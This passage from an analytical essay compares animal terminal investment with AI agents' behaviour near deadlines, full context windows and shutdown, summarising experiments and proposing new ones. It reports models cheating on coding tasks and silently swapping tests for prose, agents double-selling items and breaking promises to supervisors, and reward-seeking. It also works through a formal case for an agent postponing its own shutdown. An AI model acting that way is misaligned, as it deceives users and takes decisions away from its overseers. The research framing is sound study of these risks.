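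The models without a countdown could negotiate. When the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, the same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time. Their mistake was to keep bargaining as though they had plenty of time, which is the reverse of context anxiety.

Sehgal and colleagues also tried telling the models at every turn that a deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency, without saying how much time was left. This produced more deals than the countdown. The message was the same throughout each negotiation, so the models were responding to the words more than to the time left.

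Other ways of presenting the time had mixed effects. In a later round of experiments, one group had to estimate the remaining time for itself before each move. The table shows the share of negotiations in that round that ended in a deal.

| Model | Limit given once | Estimates the time itself | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1 (ChatGPT version) | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
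| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Estimating the time helped GPT-5.1 more than the countdown did, but helped GPT-4.1 less. It did not help GPT-5-mini, and in a version without the simulated speaking time it lowered that model's deal rate at the shortest limit from 98% to 21%. Repeating the original limit at every turn helped GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 a little but did not help GPT-5-mini.

Sehgal and colleagues tested ten models or settings, and the countdown clearly helped in only five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal with or without it, so its results show little about how it handles time. In a second, harder negotiation, no group reached a deal more than 5% of the time. The researchers also didn't compare the models with people, who may do badly too if they hear the deadline only once.

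Thinking can use up the time. One small model, Qwen3-8B, reached a deal in about 31% of negotiations with reasoning switched off and at most 3% with it on, because it spent so long reasoning that it could send only a few messages. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites a similar result from a different test, where models did worse on time-sensitive tasks when they put in more effort. It also cites work showing that reasoning models under time pressure can stop reasoning and give a wrong answer, which is a form of cutting corners.

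### A budget the model can see and a limit it can't

A small informal experiment separates being told about a limit from running into one. *Does Claude get desperate when it’s running out of tokens?*, a 2026 blog post, reports 250 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five tasks, such as fixing bugs and writing code from a description. In one condition, the model read in its prompt that about 500 tokens were left, although it had far more. In another, the software cut off every answer at 250 tokens without warning the model.

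With the false budget, all the answers were correct, as they were with no limit. On a task that asked for a plan followed by code, the plan was about a third shorter relative to the code, so the model worked faster, at least in its planning, with no measured loss. With the hidden limit, the software cut off 82% of the answers in the middle because the model wrote at its normal length. The blog post counts the resulting errors as failures under pressure, but the model couldn't have been responding to a limit it didn't know about.

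The evidence of cutting corners comes from longer conversations. After 15 earlier exchanges about coding, only 10% of the answers to one task were correct, and after 25 exchanges none were. The model had written its test cases as prose instead of runnable code, and didn't mention the change. Lack of room probably wasn't the cause, because 150,000 tokens of filler text before the question did no harm. The model may simply have copied the style of the earlier exchanges.

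The blog post's experiment was meant to detect the effects of a pattern of activity inside Sonnet 4.5. By the post's account, Anthropic's researchers had linked this pattern to desperation and found that it grew stronger as the model used up its tokens. When they strengthened it artificially, the model took more shortcuts and tried to cheat on programming tasks, sometimes with no sign of this in its wording. That would be a plausible mechanism for context anxiety. The experiment's 250 calls can't confirm it, because they measured only the model's answers, and most of the differences are rough, with 5 to 10 runs for each combination of task and condition.

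### Deadlines and broken promises

A deadline is more worrying if it leads an agent to break rules that it otherwise follows. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated online marketplace where 100 agents bought and sold second-hand goods. After 30 simulated days, the researchers copied the market, handed 20 of the agents to the model being tested, and ran the copy for another week. All agents had instructions to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. In the pressure condition, the 20 agents also had to make at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three days.

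Across five models, the pressured agents agreed to 1,921 deals, compared with 1,457 under ordinary instructions. Attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, with an increase for every model. Much of this increase may come from the larger number of deals and not from greater carelessness in each one, since the rate rose only from about 4.9 to 5.6 attempts per 100 deals. The agents had much the same stock to sell, and the marketplace didn't reserve an item when its seller accepted an offer, so more deals meant more chances to promise an item twice.

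The experiment also can't show how much the deadline contributed. The added instructions combined sales targets, a deadline for payment and a limit on the price of each purchase. An agent with a target of three sales and no deadline might have sold the same tablet twice. To isolate the deadline, the experimenters would need a third group with the same targets and no deadline.

Pressures other than time can also lead agents to cut corners. In a travel-planning test in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents broke more of the user's requirements when the job was longer or their tools were unreliable, though their plans could still look workable. An agent near the end of a long job often faces these difficulties too, so cutting corners late in a job isn't by itself evidence that the agent was responding to the approaching end.

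### A coming shutdown

None of these experiments tests what a model does when it learns that its developer is about to shut it down or replace it. A full context window ends only one session and a missed deadline makes only one answer worthless, whereas shutdown or replacement ends all use of the model. News of it doesn't reduce the room or time available for the present job, so a model that rushed or put in extra work afterward would be responding to the news itself.

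An experimenter could test whether the prospect of retirement alone makes a model rush by giving it the same job many times, with ample tokens and no deadline. Half the prompts would mention that this version will be retired after the job, and the other half would mention a routine update in a sentence of the same length. The experimenter would then compare how many tokens the model used, how much of the job it finished and how many rules it broke. Because Sehgal and colleagues found that an urgent phrase alone can change behaviour, the test would need several wordings, including some that mention the retirement without suggesting urgency.

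## What the animals and the AI agents share and where they differ

An old cricket calls for longer after an injection, and a coding agent hurries as its context window fills. Both are responding to a sign that the end is near. The table compares nine cases. Its sixth column refers to the end that the cue signals, whether or not that end is coming.

| Case | Cue | Is the cue true? | What it spends | What it loses later | Could it put off the end? | Response |
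|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected snail | Fluke larvae | Usually | Material for eggs | Not measured | Probably not | More eggs, then almost none |
| House sparrow | Vaccine | No | Energy for a second clutch | Not measured | Perhaps, by fighting infection | More replacement clutches |
| Old male booby | Bacterial molecule | No | Not measured | Not measured | Perhaps, by fighting infection | Higher breeding success |
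| Old male cricket | Dead bacteria | No | Time and energy for calling | No harm found | Perhaps, by fighting infection | More calling |
| Second-year antechinus mother | Probably age or season | Yes | Body weight | Very little, as a third season is rare | Rarely | More weight lost, more young weaned |
| Old female chamois | Age | Roughly | Less than younger females in poor years | No harm found | Perhaps, by resting | Skips poor years |
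| Hopping robot | Clock | Yes, in training | Its balance | Nothing | No | Jumps and falls |
| Coding agent (Sonnet 4.5) | Filling context window | Its estimates were too low | Quality of the work | Perhaps the user's trust | Yes, if the software clears space | Shortcuts, early stopping |
| Negotiating model (GPT-5.1) | Countdown | Yes | The chance of better terms | Nothing | No | More deals |

The theory depends most on the fifth column, because holding back only makes sense if extra effort does harm later. That column is nearly empty. For most of the animals, researchers either didn't measure the harm or found none. The robot and the negotiators had nothing to lose after the end.

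The explanation for terminal investment in animals applies fully to an AI agent only under five conditions. Past outcomes must have shaped the agent's response, as selection shaped the animal's. The agent must save something by holding back. Something of value must outlast the end, and the agent must be unable to prevent that end. Its training must also have included similar endings, with cues that were usually accurate.

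### Running a policy or reasoning about the end

A bird can work harder after an injection without inferring that it may die. In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that selection built each organism's behavioural programs in past environments, and that the organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". They later called organisms "adaptation-executers", as distinct from creatures that try to maximise their own fitness.

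Their main example is that people tend to feel little sexual interest in those they grew up with, which in the past mostly prevented incest. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups, and as adults they showed the same lack of interest in one another, although they could have married. Growing up together was a false cue of kinship but still triggered the response, as a false cue may have done in the vaccinated sparrows.

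Some biologists think animals are more flexible than this. In a passage Tooby and Cosmides quote, Robin Dunbar treats the variety of social behaviour within a species as a single rule, such as rearing as many young as possible, applied to different circumstances. An animal that pursued the most offspring by any means available would stop responding to a cue once it had good evidence that the cue was false, while an animal following an inherited program would keep responding.

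*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) draws a similar distinction between a system that training has optimised for a purpose and one that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. It calls a trained network of the second kind a mesa-optimizer. The hopping robot need not be a mesa-optimizer, because training favoured policies that ended with a jump, and the robot could run such a policy without comparing alternatives.

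Language models sometimes reason about the end, at least in what they write. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models played a repeated game in which each side could attack or hold back. When GPT-5 knew there would be ten rounds, it wrote that attacking was best in the last round and therefore, "by backward induction", in every round. Backward induction means solving the last step first and working back to the present. Barreaux and colleagues used the same method to calculate the best decisions for their tsetse flies, but the flies do not make that calculation. The 2026 paper treats the model's text as a record of the considerations it produced before acting, not as certain evidence of a hidden mental state.

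Other models barely respond to a known end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models in a game in which players contribute tokens (game counters). The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed about 2 to 3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end, which the paper attributes to a single association that the model retrieved. The smaller models did not respond to whether the game had a fixed end. In all but one of the settings tested, the largest model contributed its usual amount in a round it knew was the last, whereas people usually contribute somewhat less.

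A model can also refer to a short future in its reasoning without acting on it. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models played games that had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. A player can expect nine more rounds at 10% but only a third of a round at 75%, which leaves little time for cooperation to be returned. One OpenAI model's reasoning included the 75% chance, yet its plan was to keep cooperating to build trust. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its behavior.

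Context anxiety looks more like a learned habit than a calculation. Igbinedion and colleagues roughly halved its signs by training a model on reasoning that lacked them, without giving the model new information about its limits. They call context anxiety a modifiable behavioural policy. However, their method detects only signs that a model writes down, so the training may partly have taught the model to stop writing them.

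### What a reasoning agent is trying to get

If an agent does reason about its end, its response depends on its goal. Reinforcement learning selects policies that earn reward, but the agent doesn't necessarily pursue reward, just as a sparrow shaped by natural selection doesn't pursue fitness. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, made this argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward, and he expected that training would not produce such agents on its own. He now thinks they are more likely, partly because language models already learn what reward is from their training text.

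In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They took several versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader (the system that scores the model's work) that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. For the other copy, the documents reversed the two preferences.

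*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. The gap was small for an early version.

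The 9% is more informative for Turner's question, because in those runs the model mostly left the task undone when it had learned that the grader preferred honesty. That is close to choosing reward over completion. It doesn't prove that the model wants reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues deliberately also count models that seek approval as a means to something else. The method seems to measure what it should, because when the same group applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, the gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The gap changed much less for a second, weaker cheater. The released o3 had further training, so its behaviour may differ.

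Unlike a sparrow, which knows nothing about natural selection, a language model may have learned a good deal about the process that grades it. Near a deadline, it might respond to what it expects the grader to reward rather than to the time left. If it expects a tidy partial answer to score better than an unfinished full one, it should wrap up early, regardless of how much time remains.

### Whether there is anything to save

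*Predicting the Future* uses a strict definition of terminal investment, in which an animal facing death moves resources to breeding, substantially reducing its own upkeep and chances of survival. A language model has no upkeep to sacrifice. Its parameters are the same after a hard job as before it, so it has no need to hold back to avoid wear, and no such restraint to abandon when it gets bad news about its future.

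An agent can still use up a budget that it would otherwise need later. Suppose that it has 100,000 tokens to divide between two jobs, and that the value of each job rises with the square root of the tokens spent on it. If both jobs are certain, the best split is 50,000 each. If the second job goes ahead only with probability p, the agent should spend

100,000 / (1 + p²)

tokens on the first. That is 80,000 when p is one half, and all 100,000 when the second job is certain not to happen. If every job comes with its own 100,000 tokens, the agent has nothing to save and p makes no difference.

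Trust can also be worth preserving. In a game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each chose a quantity, and each earned less when the other chose more. Their combined earnings were highest at 3.75 each, but either could earn more at the other's expense by going higher. One agent went up to 4.5 in round 9, and play reached 5.25 in the final round, which is the most profitable reply to 4.5. Restraint was worthwhile only while the other agent could return it in later rounds. The direction of the change matches what the animal formula predicts, but two late rounds are thin evidence for the paper's claim that generosity declines continuously as the end approaches.

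Rushing helps only if it saves whatever is running out. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a game of Candy Crush, a sweet-matching puzzle, in which GPT-5.4's stated plan with ten moves left was to clear pairs fast. The game limited moves, not time, so speed didn't help. Over those ten moves, GPT-5.4 scored about half as many points as a system that kept setting up larger matches. That system also received a message that few moves were left, so urgency alone doesn't explain the difference. This was one game, chosen to show the other system's strengths, but GPT-5.4's play resembles a plant that stops growing and makes seed too early.

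### What outlasts the end

An animal's young carry its genes and can outlive it, so a parent that dies from overwork can still succeed in evolutionary terms, and the habit of overworking can spread. It can spread even where it slows the evolution of resistance to disease, a risk that *Cold shock induces a terminal investment reproductive response in C. elegans* describes for frogs infected with the chytrid fungus.

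Finished software can outlast the session in which an agent wrote it, but whether this affects the agent's behaviour depends on what its training counted. The hopping robot jumped because its training counted nothing after the time limit. By the same reasoning, scoring a coding agent only on whether its tests pass would favour last-minute patches. If training also counted how well the next session went, it would favour stopping in good time to write a careful handover. The same approaching end would then lead to opposite behaviour, much as the end of breeding affects parents differently depending on whether they have young to feed.

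A program written by an AI agent doesn't inherit the agent's policy as a chick inherits its parents' genes. A model's written reasoning can come closer to passing on its policy, because developers train new models on that reasoning, as Igbinedion and colleagues did after filtering out signs of context anxiety. Habits can pass from one model to another this way, but people choose which ones, so the process is more like breeding livestock than natural selection.

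### Whether the end can be put off

In the animal models, rushing isn't always the best strategy. An AI agent whose end is avoidable is like an infected animal below its terminal investment threshold, which does better to defend itself than to breed.

An agent can do better by trying to postpone its end even if the attempt will probably fail. Suppose, using the same numbers as for the animals, that an agent gets 2√e from putting effort e into its present job, and that its future is worth 2.5 if it continues. If the end is certain, it should put all its effort into the job and get 2. If it can instead put half its effort into postponing the end, it gets 1.41 from the job plus 2.5 times the chance that postponing works. Postponing is better if that chance is above about 23%.

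Tannira and Bettencourt reach a similar result from their rule about waiting. They show that an agent should postpone a loss while the loss grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it, so an agent that treated its own shutdown as a loss of fixed size should put it off as long as it could.

Whether it is harmless for an AI agent to try to change how or when it ends depends on the kind of ending. A coding agent that asks its software to clear the context window is protecting its work in a way its users want. An agent that interferes with a planned shutdown is taking a decision away from the people responsible for it, which would usually be a worse problem than a rushed job.

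*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 runs in which agents had no task. No agent tried to persist beyond its session or wrote negatively about its interrupted existence. This is only partly reassuring, because the agents had no unfinished work to protect and nobody had threatened to shut them down. Under the formula used for animals, an agent that expects to gain nothing in the future has no reason to protect that future.

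### Endings in training

Tooby and Cosmides argue that an adaptation fits the conditions that shaped it, which they call the environment of evolutionary adaptedness. This is a statistical summary of past environments, weighted by how often each occurred and how much it affected reproduction, rather than a particular place or time. A single change in conditions can make an old adaptation misfire, as happened when kibbutzim raised unrelated children together.

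For an AI agent, the equivalent is its training, with each situation weighted by how often it occurred and how strongly it affected the reward. A robot trained on 300-step episodes has been through thousands of real endings. A language model has probably reached many token limits in training, but some software now clears the context window, so a nearly full window no longer always means the work is about to end.

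Shutdown is different because training can't reward a model for how it acts before its own retirement unless developers include such scenarios. Without them, a model told that it will be retired can draw only on related experience, such as deadlines, full context windows and human writing about death, dismissal and rogue computers. The paper on agents without tasks gives training on human text as the most plausible explanation for what its agents did. If a model's response to news of shutdown came from such text, it could look like terminal investment, resignation or resistance, depending on which stories the prompt resembled.

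The discount rate has the same problem. An animal's impatience should partly reflect the dangers its ancestors faced. But Tannira and Bettencourt point out that engineers mostly choose a learning agent's rate to make training easier, so an impatient agent may never have faced any danger.

### Arguments for and against the analogy

The best argument for the analogy is that selection and training both shape a policy through its outcomes, without the animal or the agent needing to understand why the policy works. When those outcomes include an end, such as death or a deadline, both processes should produce policies that respond to signs of it, and those policies will also respond to false signs. People changed the behaviour of both the old boobies and Sonnet 4.5 by changing the cue, without changing when the end would actually come.

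A sceptic can object that the shared mathematics is too general to show a shared cause. Tannira and Bettencourt's rule also applies to when a mine owner should extract ore and when a worker should retire. Similar choices can also have different causes, such as faster discounting or a reward that grows more slowly. This is a good objection to inferring from the formula that a language model "fears" the end of its window, but a weaker one to using the formula to decide what to measure. The formula includes the factors that should matter, such as the value of the future and how much of it present effort puts at risk.

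The best argument against the analogy is that animals may have no general response to carry over. Foo and colleagues found no average rise in breeding after a simulated infection. Even two kinds of cricket differ. The Pacific field crickets that Rutkowski and colleagues tested responded to age alone, while the decorated crickets tested in 2018 responded to age and dose together. Duffield and colleagues wrote in 2020 that any generalisation has to wait for more comparisons between species. If results from one kind of cricket don't predict another's behaviour, they can hardly predict that of an AI agent, which also has no body to wear out.

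A defender can answer that the threshold model allows for both restraint and extra effort, so an average near zero doesn't refute it. Budgets and trust can also play the role that the body plays in animals, when they carry over from one job to the next. But because the theory allows either response, it is useful for AI agents only if someone first measures what the agent has to save and whether it could avert the end.

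On balance, the analogy is sound for agents trained under real time limits, such as the hopping robot. For context anxiety, it is a reasonable hypothesis about where the habit came from. It is weakest for shutdown, where an agent may have nothing to save and no relevant training.

### An agent told its shutdown date

The explanations make different predictions about an agent that learns when its developer will shut it down. The table lists these predictions for a job the agent has ample room to finish.

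| Explanation of the agent's behaviour | If the date is final | If the agent could get the date postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal investment | Spends saved budget and trust on the present job | Does less of the job and tries to postpone the date |
| Reward-seeking | No change, unless the news alters what it expects the grader to reward | No change, with the same exception |
| Habit learned from deadlines | Wraps up early or takes shortcuts, depending on the wording | The same as for a final date |
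| Nothing to save and no learned habit | No change | No change |

A result in the first column alone would often be ambiguous, because an agent that cut corners might be using up trust it no longer needed or repeating a habit. Telling the agent that it could appeal the shutdown decision would help distinguish these explanations, since terminal investment predicts that it would shift towards trying to postpone the date, and a habit would not produce that shift. Changing the reward would identify reward-seekers, which should take more care if they learned that graders would check their work after the shutdown, regardless of what they had to save.

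The shutdown date may have little effect on an AI agent whose sessions last an hour and leave no memory behind. Each session ends within the hour anyway, so a shutdown in 30 days doesn't shorten the future of any session before the last. Terminal investment predicts that the response will grow as the shutdown approaches only in agents that carry something from one session to the next, such as a shared budget, a reputation or a memory file. The response should be larger when they have more of it to lose.

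The two-job example can be used to test whether an agent is responding to its own end or only to the loss of later work. An experimenter would give each agent 100,000 tokens for two jobs, then announce that another model will do the second job with its own tokens. The experimenter would tell half the agents that this is because they will be shut down after the first job, and the other half that it is a routine schedule change. If the agents are simply budgeting well, both groups should spend up to 100,000 tokens on the first job instead of 50,000. Only a difference between the groups would be evidence that the shutdown itself affected the agents.
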